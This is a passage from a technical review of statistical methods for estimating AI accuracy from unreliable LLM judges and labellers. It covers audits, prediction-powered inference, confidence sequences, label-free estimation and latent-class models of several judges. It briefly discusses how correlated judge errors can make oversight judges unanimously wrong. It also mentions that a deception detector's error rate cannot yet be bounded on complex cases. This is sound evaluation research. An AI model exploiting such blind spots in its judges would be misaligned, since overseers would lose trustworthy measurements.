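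If every item has the same audit probability and the prediction is the raw verdict, the method amounts to prediction-powered inference (PPI) on a random sample. The raw verdict is usually an inefficient prediction, which is why PPI gave wider intervals than PPI++. When the labeller's error rates vary with features of the input, Chen and colleagues suggest predicting correctness from those features as well as the verdict.

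### Two hundred audits of 2,000 items

Suppose the test set in the running example has 2,000 items and the evaluator can get trusted labels for 200 of them. The table assumes that the predictions equal the true share of correct outputs in each group. Predictions estimated from a small audit would be somewhat less precise. The last column shows how many randomly chosen items would need trusted labels to reach the same precision without the labeller.

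| What the estimate uses | Standard error | Equivalent trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Audited labels alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Audited labels and raw verdicts | 0.030 | 270 |
| Predictions by verdict | 0.028 | 300 |
| Predictions by region and verdict | 0.025 | 380 |
| The same predictions, with the best allocation of labels | 0.022 | 480 |

For the same number of labels, auditing a random sample also gives a more precise estimate than weighting an old calibration set. With 200 labels and 1,000 test items, weighting gave a 95% margin of about ±0.11. Auditing 200 of the same 1,000 items, with predictions by region and verdict, would give about ±0.05.

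Knowing whether an item is familiar helps because 99% of accepted outputs are correct on familiar items, but only 56% are correct on unfamiliar ones.

### Spreading the labels

A uniform audit would use 77 of its 200 labels on familiar items that the labeller accepted, where experts would nearly always agree with it. The variance is lowest when the audit probability in each group is proportional to the standard deviation of correctness within that group, √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct outputs. The standard deviation is 0.50 for unfamiliar accepted items and 0.11 for familiar accepted ones, so the audit should sample the unfamiliar ones at about 4.4 times the rate.

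| Group | Items | Share correct | Best audit probability | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, accepted | 770 | 98.7% | 3.8% | 15% |
| Familiar, rejected | 230 | 17.4% | 12.9% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar, accepted | 680 | 55.9% | 16.8% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar, rejected | 320 | 6.3% | 8.2% | 13% |

The evaluator does not know these shares in advance and may badly overestimate the labeller in some group. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit probability for every item. Without one, an evaluator who fully trusted the labeller on familiar items might never audit the ones it accepted, and the estimate could be biased. A tiny probability is also risky. At 0.5%, each audited item counts as 200 items, so finding one unexpected error among 2,000 items would lower the score by about ten percentage points.

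Evaluators can estimate the shares from a randomised pilot audit and use them to allocate the remaining labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a uniform audit had a variance 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. Using a pilot followed by a second wave reduced this excess only to 7.6% with 20,000 agent runs, but to 1.8% with 500,000. In the running example, uniform auditing gives a variance 28% above that of the ideal allocation, so better allocation could help more, but most of the improvement still comes from good predictions.

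Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, applied the same idea to fixed groups of items, called strata. People label a set number of items from each stratum. The evaluator then applies PPI++ within each stratum and averages the estimates, weighting each by its stratum's share of the test set. Each stratum has its own λ, the weight on the automatic ratings. The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its share of the test set times the spread of the errors that remain after using those ratings.

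In one simulation by Fisch and colleagues, the automatic rater's bias differed between two equally large strata. Ordinary PPI++ pooled the strata, so the difference in bias acted as noise, and the estimate was barely better than one from the human labels alone. The stratified version was much more precise. On Seahorse, a collection of machine-written summaries in several languages, they formed ten strata from the automatic rater's scores. Combining 300 human ratings with the automatic ratings then gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone.

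Stratifying an audit can make it less accurate than a simple random sample if the evaluator divides the labels equally among the strata. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, which was very unevenly distributed. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 when labels were proportional to the size of each stratum, and 2.41 under the ideal allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. All of these estimates are unbiased even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, because confidence determines only the grouping.

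### Active evaluation

Recent work extends allocation from groups to individual items. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, set the audit probability in proportion to the cheap rater's expected error on each item, and always label items above a certain level of uncertainty. They also ask how many items to audit when cheap ratings cost money too. If every item has the same probability of an audit, the best share to audit is:

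√((cost of a cheap rating ÷ cost of a trusted label) × E ÷ (V − E))

Here V is the variance of the trusted labels and E is the average squared error of the predictions. If a trusted label costs 100 times as much as a cheap rating, the evaluator in the running example should audit about 18% of items when using raw verdicts and 10% when using predictions by region and verdict. The money saved on labels pays for scoring more items. If E is close to or larger than V, the cheap ratings are not worth buying, and the evaluator should get a trusted label for every item.

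In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. Active auditing reached a typical error of five percentage points at about 40% of the cost of using the stronger rater alone. They chose the audit probabilities using data on other pairs of models. An evaluator without such data has to use some labels to learn where the weaker rater is unreliable, and the gains were smaller in the experiments that used 200 initial labels for this.

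Choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than a fixed audit rate on the full Chatbot Arena data and on a question-answering dataset. The cheap rater's uncertainty estimates varied little between items and were often a poor guide to its errors. Choosing items with perfect knowledge of those errors would often have helped much more. Poor uncertainty estimates matter most on unfamiliar inputs, where a labeller may be both confident and wrong. Error rates from a pilot audit are therefore a safer basis for allocating audits than the labeller's stated confidence, and the minimum audit probability limits the damage when either is wrong.

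A single weight on a labeller's verdicts can discard most of their information when the labeller's usefulness varies greatly across inputs. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which predictions are positively correlated with the truth in one part of the input space and negatively correlated in another. The correlations cancel, so PPI++ sets its single weight, λ, to zero and ignores the predictions. Using the predictions only where they are informative lowers the variance without adding bias, provided the evaluator applies the same filter to labelled and unlabelled items. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) instead gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, so a judge that is unreliable on one pair has little influence there.

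The same approach can reduce the cost of running a system when a trusted answer key already exists. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, and use those predictions to choose which questions to ask it. On two collections of benchmarks, their method matched the precision of uniform sampling while asking as few as a fifth as many questions.

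### Comparing four agents

Ameur and colleagues also tested auditing on the four-agent benchmark where a fixed Rogan–Gladen correction never recovered the full ranking in 250 repetitions. That correction's bias reached 0.245 for one agent, whereas the audited estimates had a bias below 0.003 for every agent and usually recovered the ranking. The audited estimates' 95% intervals contained the true success rate 93.9% of the time with uniform auditing and 95.0% with allocation by uncertainty. The two methods' average errors were also close, at 0.023 and 0.021 respectively.

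The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live LLM judges. The audit is unbiased because its items are selected at random, so its lack of bias depends less on how they built the benchmark than the size of the fixed correction's bias does.

Random selection does not make tasks independent. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, 18.8% of runs produced at least one false claim that two systems differed. Analysing the results by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

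### Checking the results during an audit

Trusted labels often arrive gradually. An evaluator who stops collecting them once the interval looks narrow enough, or once two systems seem clearly different, is more likely to get a misleading result. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance, and each further check adds another chance of being misled by random variation.

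Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the confidence interval after each of up to 3,000 agent runs. Ordinary intervals contained the true value at every recalculation in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to all contain the true value, did so in 99.5%.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible value of the true accuracy, starting each bet with a stake of 1. Suppose the bet against 0.70 is that the true accuracy is lower. An item with a prediction of 0.56 and a 10% audit probability contributes 0.56 to the estimate if nobody audits it, −5.04 if an audit finds it incorrect and 4.96 if an audit finds it correct. With a bet size of 0.05, the stake is multiplied by 1 + 0.05 × (0.70 − contribution), which is 1.007, 1.287 and 0.787 in the three cases.

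If the candidate value is true, the bet is fair and the stake does not grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the evaluator looks. If the candidate is false, well-chosen bets eventually make the stake grow. At any moment, the 95% confidence sequence contains the values whose stakes are still below 20. Ameur and colleagues average over several bet sizes in both directions, so the stake can grow whether the candidate is too high or too low.

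This protection makes the intervals wider. Ameur and colleagues report that the confidence sequence was wider than the ordinary interval at the final look, but they don't say by how much. For normally distributed data, a widely used type of confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval at the sample size it is tuned for, and the ratio is larger at other sample sizes. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as much data. An evaluator who needs only five looks can instead calculate a 99% interval at each look. These intervals are about 1.3 times as wide as a single 95% interval, and there is at least a 95% chance that all five contain the true value.

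Very low audit probabilities widen a confidence sequence further, because a rare audit can change the stake so much that only small bets are safe. Hsu and Shekhar studied this effect for an evaluator choosing which benchmark questions to ask in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In their synthetic tests, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes gave narrower intervals than more elaborate rules. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee also requires the accuracy being estimated to stay the same throughout, so it no longer applies if developers update the agent partway through.

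### Improving the trusted labels

An audit estimates how often the experts would accept the system's outputs, which equals the true accuracy only if the experts make no mistakes or their mistakes cancel out. Suppose the experts in the running example accept one in ten of the incorrect outputs on unfamiliar items. Those incorrect outputs make up 30% of the test set, so the audit's estimate centres on 0.63 instead of 0.60. Auditing more outputs would narrow the interval around 0.63. The experts may make these mistakes where the audit relies on them most, because the best allocation sends 57% of their labels to outputs on unfamiliar items that the labeller has already accepted.

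Giving experts more time per item can reduce total error, even if it means fewer labels. With the best allocation, an estimate from 200 quick labels would have a standard error of 0.022 and a bias of 0.03, for a typical total error of 0.037. If doubling the time per item halved the bias to 0.015, an estimate from 100 careful labels would have a standard error of 0.031 and a typical total error of 0.034. When hard items take longer to label, a standard result from survey sampling says to divide their audit probability by the square root of their relative labeling time, so an item that takes four times as long should have half the audit probability it would otherwise have.

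With tools, a reviewer can test an answer instead of judging whether it seems plausible, for example by running a program on new inputs, repeating a calculation or reading a cited source. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the stronger rater to be another AI system, perhaps one with tools or more time to reason. In their Chatbot Arena test, they used the majority verdict from ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash as the stronger rating, so they estimated that model's preferences, not people's. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the labeller, in which case the audit would not detect or correct them.

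A panel helps if its members are usually right and make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 18% of items, so each item needs about 2.2 reviews on average. A panel helps much less on items like the disputed X-rays, where each reviewer is barely better than chance or most of them share a mistake.

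Later events sometimes show whether an output was correct. A software patch may fail in use, or a follow-up test may contradict a diagnosis. Such outcomes can reveal mistakes that no reviewer noticed, but they arrive late and may have other causes. They may also exist only for accepted outputs, since nobody learns how a rejected patch would have performed. Using only the available outcomes would then reintroduce verification bias.

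The same problem arises if experts cannot decide on some audited items and the evaluator drops them. The undecided items are probably harder than the rest, so the remaining labels no longer come from a random sample. The evaluator can send those items to a stronger reviewer, or report how the estimate would change if the system's answers to them were all correct or all incorrect.

Evaluators can also audit the experts by having a random subset of the trusted labels rechecked with the strongest procedure available. Suppose the 200 labels come from a uniform audit, with predictions by region and verdict, and specialists recheck 40 of them. Adding the average difference between the specialists' labels and the original labels to the estimate would remove the three-point bias if the specialists made no mistakes. It would also raise the standard error from 0.025 to about 0.035, so the typical total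 error would fall only from 0.039 to 0.035. Any mistakes the specialists share with the original experts would remain in the estimate, and the interval would not account for them.

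## Estimating performance without trusted labels

An audit needs trusted labels for some of the current inputs, but an evaluator may be unable to get any. Users' conversations may be too private to show to experts, or a decision may be due before experts can review anything. The evaluator can still study how the system behaves on the new inputs, compare several labellers' verdicts, or work out which scores are possible given older labels. Each approach replaces the missing labels with an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot fully confirm.

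### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, and the average of these probabilities is a simple estimate of accuracy. It is often too high on unfamiliar inputs, where systems tend to stay confident while making more mistakes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that does not take the probabilities at face value. They called it average thresholded confidence, and it works as follows:

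1. Run the system on older inputs that have trusted labels, and record its confidence and its accuracy.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of outputs above it equals the accuracy.
3. Run the system on the new inputs, and report the share of outputs above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

In the running example, the system is right on 76% of the calibration set, so the evaluator picks the confidence threshold that 76% of those outputs exceed. If 80% of outputs on familiar items and 40% on unfamiliar ones exceed it, the estimate for the test set is 60%, which is correct. But the system might be overconfident on unfamiliar items, so that 77% of outputs on familiar items and 70% on unfamiliar ones exceed the threshold. In that case, 76% of the calibration outputs would still exceed it, but the estimate for the test set would be 73% instead of 60%.

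Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. On natural variations of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its average error was 0.8 percentage points, against 6.0 for average confidence. It did much worse when the new images showed subtypes that were missing from the training data. The average error rose from 4.2 points on familiar subtypes to 11.4 on new ones for living things, and from 10.3 to 18.3 for objects. The other methods they tested did even worse on new subtypes.

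*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) refines this method by setting a separate confidence threshold for each predicted class. This helps if the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different classes, but each threshold must still be valid for the new inputs.

### Agreement between models

Another method uses a whole collection of models. Researchers had noticed that when they plotted many models' accuracy on new inputs against their accuracy on old ones, the points often fell close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the new inputs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Their simplest algorithm has four steps:

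1. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on the old inputs and on the new ones.
2. Apply the probit transformation, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, and fit a line to the pairs.
3. Check that the pairs lie close to the line.
4. Use the line to convert each model's accuracy on the old inputs into an estimate for the new ones.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard image test, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. If a model is right on 95% of the old images, the probit of its accuracy is 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on the new images. The line fitted to the models' actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

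The table shows results for a slightly more elaborate version of the algorithm. R² measures how well a line fits and is 1 for a perfect fit. Errors are in percentage points.

| New inputs | R² of the agreement line | Average error, agreement | Average error, thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new version | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2, a new version of ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
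| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The main advantage over thresholded confidence is that the evaluator can see signs that the method may fail without needing labels. For the cancer and wildlife images, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line. A good fit is less conclusive, because accuracy can have a different slope. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for accuracy.

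The method also needs models that make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes on the new inputs, their agreement stays high while their accuracy falls. This is a serious concern for language models because developers often build several from the same base model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined fine-tuned copies of single base models. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training data agreed too often on new inputs for the method to work. Copies whose final layer started from different random values disagreed enough, as did models built from different bases.

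With a varied collection of GPT, OPT and Llama models, the method's estimates for questions about Amazon reviews were off by an average of 3.6% of the true score. Thresholded confidence was off by 24%, although the researchers had to adapt it to this task. The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning for the task, and people now use most chatbots this way, with only a prompt.

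### Results for prompted language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for signals that a single language model produces while answering. The most extensive, *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026), tested nine open models on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. It used answers with known correctness from one to four benchmarks to set up its method, then estimated accuracy on the rest. Its signals were statistics of the model's uncertainty about each successive token.

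Thresholded confidence had a median error of 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the statistic. The most accurate statistic was the highest uncertainty reached anywhere in the response. An average error of 8 points is about what an evaluator would get from 25 randomly chosen trusted labels if the system were right half the time. The method takes little work, but it can replace only a very small audit.

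Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained classifiers on several statistics at once. The choice of labelled benchmarks mattered more than the design of the classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points for every model with one benchmark, and 6 to 16 points with four. A classifier trained only on easy questions has few examples of failure to learn from, and pairing an easy benchmark with a very hard one worked well for some models. The average error with such a pair was 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini but 15 for GPT-OSS 20B.

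The results were more mixed for open-ended conversations, where the task was to predict an LLM judge's average score in each of 11 categories. For four of the nine models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why the models differed, and good results on the benchmarks did not guarantee good results on conversations. Because the target was the judge's score, even a perfect prediction would reproduce the judge's mistakes.

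How well other signals predict performance also depends on the model. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average confidence on unlabelled tables of data was strongly correlated with its performance on them, but the correlation was much weaker for the other models tested. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measured how spread out a model's internal representations are. In one set of results, the spread rose steadily with the share of correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the spread changed by less than twice its standard error between 30% and 100% correct.

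*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used agreement between answers to set a model's confidence on mathematics questions. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 points, compared with 14 for the model's token probabilities. The method's statistical guarantee does not apply under this kind of shift, so the result is experimental and may not hold for other shifts.

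### Why no method works for every shift

An invented example shows a basic cause of these mixed results. In it, an evaluator has 1,000 old outputs with trusted labels, and the system reports either high or low confidence in each.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 400 | 100 |
| Low confidence | 100 | 400 |

On 1,000 new inputs without labels, the system reports high confidence in 620 outputs. If, as before, 80% of high-confidence outputs and 20% of low-confidence outputs are correct, its accuracy is 0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 57%.

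Alternatively, suppose the system still reports high confidence in 80% of its correct outputs and 20% of its incorrect ones. Then the accuracy a satisfies 0.80 × a + 0.20 × (1 − a) = 0.62, so a is 70%. Thresholded confidence gives a third estimate, 62%, because half of the old outputs were correct and half had high confidence.

More unlabelled data would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict that 62% of outputs will be high-confidence. PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen differed earlier in the same choice, applied to the labeller's verdict instead of the system's confidence.

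Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even an evaluator with complete knowledge of the old labelled inputs and unlimited new inputs without labels could not, in general, determine a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. Doing so for every possible classifier requires assumptions strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each new input, which makes estimating accuracy as hard as working out the best possible answers. A method can still work for particular classifiers or kinds of shift, but it must fail for others.

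According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. This assumption fails when the correct answer depends on something outside the input. For example, the correct answer to a question about who holds an office depends on when the user asks. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that shifts in information a language model cannot get from the text can also compromise its evaluation.

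Low errors on benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about a new shift than about the shifts in those benchmarks, particularly if the new shift brings in unfamiliar kinds of input, where Garg and colleagues found the largest errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that after a shift, confidence may stop tracking accuracy, and agreement may rise while predictions are consistently wrong.

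### Inferring the truth from several judges

An evaluator can also ask several judges to grade the same outputs and infer the judges' error rates from the pattern of agreement among their verdicts. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to do this for doctors who had assessed the same patients when nobody knew the true answers. Statisticians call such models latent-class models because the true class of each item is hidden.

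When applied to LLM judges, the calculation can start by provisionally treating the majority verdict on each output as correct. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity against these verdicts, then recalculates the probability that each output is correct, giving more weight to judges that appear more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population gives three independent proportions, because there are four possible pairs of results and their shares add up to 1. The six proportions match the six unknowns: two disease rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. The tests must have the same error rates in both populations, and their mistakes must be independent once the true condition is known. The two regions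 of the running example could not serve as the populations, because the labeller's specificity is 0.95 in one and 0.50 in the other.

With three judges, one population is enough. Ameur and colleagues give the equations for judges that do better than chance and err independently once the correctness of the output is known. Such judges agree more often than their acceptance rates alone would predict, because their verdicts all follow the truth to some extent. If a is the true accuracy and J₁ and J₂ are two judges' Youden indices, the covariance between their verdicts is:

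c₁₂ = a × (1 − a) × J₁ × J₂

The other two pairs have matching equations. One more equation uses all three judges. For each output, take every judge's verdict (1 or 0) minus that judge's acceptance rate, and multiply the three differences. The average of these products is:

T = a × (1 − a) × (1 − 2a) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

Combining the equations removes the unknown Youden indices:

T² ÷ (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2a)² ÷ (a × (1 − a))

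The evaluator can calculate the left-hand side from the verdicts. Suppose the covariances are 0.1152, 0.0960 and 0.0720, and T is −0.01152. The left-hand side is then 0.167, so a × (1 − a) is 0.24 and the accuracy is either 0.40 or 0.60. T is negative only if more than half of the outputs are correct, so the accuracy must be 0.60. Substituting 0.60 into the covariance equations gives Youden indices of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

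### When judges share mistakes

Judges that tend to make mistakes on the same outputs agree more often than independent judges would, and in the equations this extra agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that the errors of judges 2 and 3 in this example have a modest correlation of 0.17, both on correct outputs and on incorrect ones. The estimated accuracy falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, but the estimated Youden index drops from 0.80 to 0.67 for judge 1 and rises from 0.60 to 0.71 for judge 2. Judge 2 now appears better than judge 1, which is in fact the best of the three.

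The error in the estimate can be much larger when all the judges share a weakness. In the running example, suppose three judges each have the labeller's error rates. The estimate then depends on how their mistakes are related.

| Judges' mistakes | Where the evaluator applies the equations | Estimated accuracy (true value 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent within each region | Each region separately | 0.60 |
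| Independent within each region | Whole test set at once | 0.72 |
| The same 150 wrong outputs fool every judge | Either | 0.75 |

The middle row shows that a difference between regions is enough to make the judges' errors dependent. All three judges are strict on familiar items and lenient on unfamiliar ones, so their errors cluster even though the judges err independently of one another within each region. Solving the equations separately for each region removes this problem if the evaluator has chosen the right regions.

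It doesn't help in the last row, where half of the 300 incorrect outputs on unfamiliar items look correct to every judge. Each judge accepts 95% of the outputs that look correct and rejects 95% of the others. Because 600 correct outputs and 150 incorrect ones look correct, the equations return 0.75, which is further from the truth than the raw score of 0.725. They also give every judge a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The verdicts fit the model perfectly, so a test of fit would not detect the error, and adding more judges with the same weakness would only make the incorrect estimate of 0.75 more precise.

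There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. The analysis of web-agent judges that Ameur and colleagues cite also found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between judges' verdicts on runs with the same outcome and similar length. Two of those judges used the same underlying model, and some of the dependence may also come from features of the runs other than length. In the safety-judge tests described earlier, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on wrong verdicts.

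Choosing judges from different developers may not be enough to make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models, reports that on one leaderboard's data, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike*, also from 2025, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves.

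When judges may share mistakes, an evaluator can set a limit on how dependent their errors are and report the range of accuracies compatible with that limit. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, the true accuracy was 0.525, and the equations for independent judges gave 0.502. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597. Allowing for half as much gave a range of 0.457 to 0.547, which also contained the true accuracy.

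An evaluator cannot tell from three judges' verdicts how much dependence to allow for. Ameur and colleagues say that the limit on dependence must come from other evidence, such as human labels on similar outputs. Without such evidence, an evaluator can show how the estimate changes as the assumed dependence grows, but has no basis for choosing one range. The full range of 0.413 to 0.597 relied on knowing how the simulation worked, and it is still about as wide as a 95% interval from 115 randomly chosen trusted labels.

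In another simulation, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as dependence increased. Auditing 10% of the outputs kept the error below 0.01 at every level of dependence.

### Which system is better

A developer choosing between two systems may need to know only which one is more accurate. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when judges' verdicts can establish the correct order of systems without any trusted labels. For correct-or-incorrect grading, one judge is enough if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. A higher acceptance rate then always means a higher accuracy, although the accuracies remain unknown. For example, if a judge accepts 50% of one system's outputs and 60% of another's, the true accuracies are 50% and 60% for a perfect judge, but 33% and 50% for a judge with 90% sensitivity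 and 70% specificity.

The result also holds if each judge grades its own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges and four systems. It does not cover judges whose error rates differ between other developers' systems, as Mistral Large's did when it graded biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

With three or more grades, even unlimited data from a judge that treats every system alike may not be enough to rank the systems. In the table's invented example, a wrong answer earns 0 points, a partly correct one 1 and a correct one 2.

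| | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's grades | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.00 |
| System B, judge's grades | 38% | 20% | 42% | 1.04 |
| System A, true grades if the judge is too harsh | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.20 |
| System B, true grades if the judge is too harsh | 28% | 30% | 42% | 1.14 |

System B is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but system A is better if the judge's only mistake is marking a third of the partly correct answers as wrong. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so only trusted labels or outside knowledge of the judge could show which case holds. The problem is smaller when one system has many more correct answers and many fewer wrong ones, because most plausible judges would then rank the systems in the same order.

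Vossler and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model, which combines the judges' grades with stated beliefs about how the judges behave. They tested it on 19 language models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions graded as correct or incorrect, the model's 95% intervals contained a system's true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary resampling, which accounts only for sampling noise. On olympiad mathematics, which was graded on three levels, the rates were 56% for the Bayesian model and 54% for resampling. The Bayesian rate rose to 72% when the model allowed for judges treating systems somewhat differently, and to 90% when it allowed for large differences. Uncertainty about the judges was thus a larger problem than sampling noise on the mathematics questions.

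### Bounds for unchecked regions

In regions where nobody has checked the labeller, the evaluator can let the system's accuracy take any value from 0 to 1 rather than make an assumption about the labeller. This gives a range for overall accuracy. The lower end is the accuracy if every output in the unchecked regions is incorrect, and the upper end is the accuracy if they are all correct, so the width of the range equals the unchecked share of the test set.

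Suppose the running example's calibration set had contained only familiar items. The evaluator would know that the system is right on 80% of familiar items, which make up half of the test set and so contribute 0.40 to the overall accuracy. Unfamiliar items could contribute anything from 0 to 0.50, so the true accuracy would be between 0.40 and 0.90, apart from sampling noise. Further assumptions narrow the range.

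| Assumption about unfamiliar items | Possible accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| The system is no better on them than on familiar items | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| The labeller's sensitivity is still 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| Its sensitivity is still 0.95 and its specificity is at least 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| Its sensitivity and specificity are both still 0.95 | 0.75 |

It is often reasonable to assume that the system is no better on unfamiliar items than on familiar ones, and this assumption doesn't involve the labeller. The third row uses the labeller's verdicts. The labeller accepted 68% of the outputs on unfamiliar items, so if it accepts 95% of correct outputs, at most 72% can be correct.

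Assuming that the labeller is equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar inputs reduces the range to a single estimate of 0.75, which is wrong by 15 points. Many evaluators make this assumption without stating it when they reuse old error rates. Setting out the alternative assumptions shows readers how much of the precision comes from data and how much from beliefs about the labeller.

Ameur and colleagues give a similar example with four kinds of agent run. The supported kinds contributed 0.445 to the success rate and the unsupported kinds made up 20% of the runs, so the overall rate had to be between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating the labeller's error rates from short runs gave an estimate of 0.431, which was below the lowest possible value. Calculating the range can therefore show that an extrapolation is wrong even when the range is too wide to serve as an estimate.

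A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If a developer requires an accuracy of 0.95 before release, a system with a range of 0.40 to 0.90 fails, whatever its accuracy on unfamiliar items. The same system passes if it only has to beat an existing tool that is right 35% of the time on the same items. If the requirement is 0.70, the data are not enough to decide, and the evaluator knows that more information is needed about unfamiliar items. Trusted labels for fifty randomly chosen unfamiliar items would typically narrow the range to about 0.53 to 0.67, which is enough to reject the system under the 0.70 requirement.

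Bounds are much less useful when evaluators divide the inputs into many small groups. In the earlier simulation with 48 kinds of agent run, the bounds would be about 0.79 apart with 600 trusted labels and still 0.20 apart with 4,800.

Researchers can at best check a deception detector on simple, reflex-like cases, so more labels cannot yet narrow the range of the estimated deception rate. If complex cases made up 30% of the test set, that range would be at least 30 percentage points wide, because anywhere from none to all of those cases could be deceptive.

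## Reporting uncertainty in the ground truth

A range such as 0.40 to 0.90 clearly shows how much is unknown. Most scores have a much narrower error bar or none at all, and a narrow error bar can leave out the largest sources of uncertainty.

### Four sources of uncertainty

In the running example, the raw score was 0.725 on 1,000 test items. The ordinary 95% error bar is 1.96 × √(0.725 × 0.275 ÷ 1,000), or ±0.028.

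| Source of uncertainty | In the running example | Covered by the ordinary error bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Another 1,000 items would give a slightly different score | Yes |
| Estimates of the labeller's error rates | Specificity on unfamiliar items may rest on about 12 incorrect outputs | No |
| Variation between repeated verdicts | The labeller may accept an output on one run and reject it on the next | Partly |
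| Items with no single right answer | Two experts may have good reasons for opposite labels | No |

Ameur and colleagues point out that the score on a fixed benchmark is no longer random once every outcome is known. An error bar on that score is useful only for a claim about a wider set of tasks, and Fiedler notes that such a claim requires the test items to be representative of that set.

The error bar partly covers the variation between repeated verdicts, because it measures the spread of verdicts across items, and randomness in each verdict adds to that spread. If a second run of the labeller would change 10% of the verdicts, independently from item to item, this randomness would account for about a quarter of the raw score's variance. Averaging many verdicts per item would then narrow the error bar from ±0.028 to ±0.024. But a new judge model or a reworded grading prompt can move many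 verdicts in the same direction, and a single run gives no information about such shifts.

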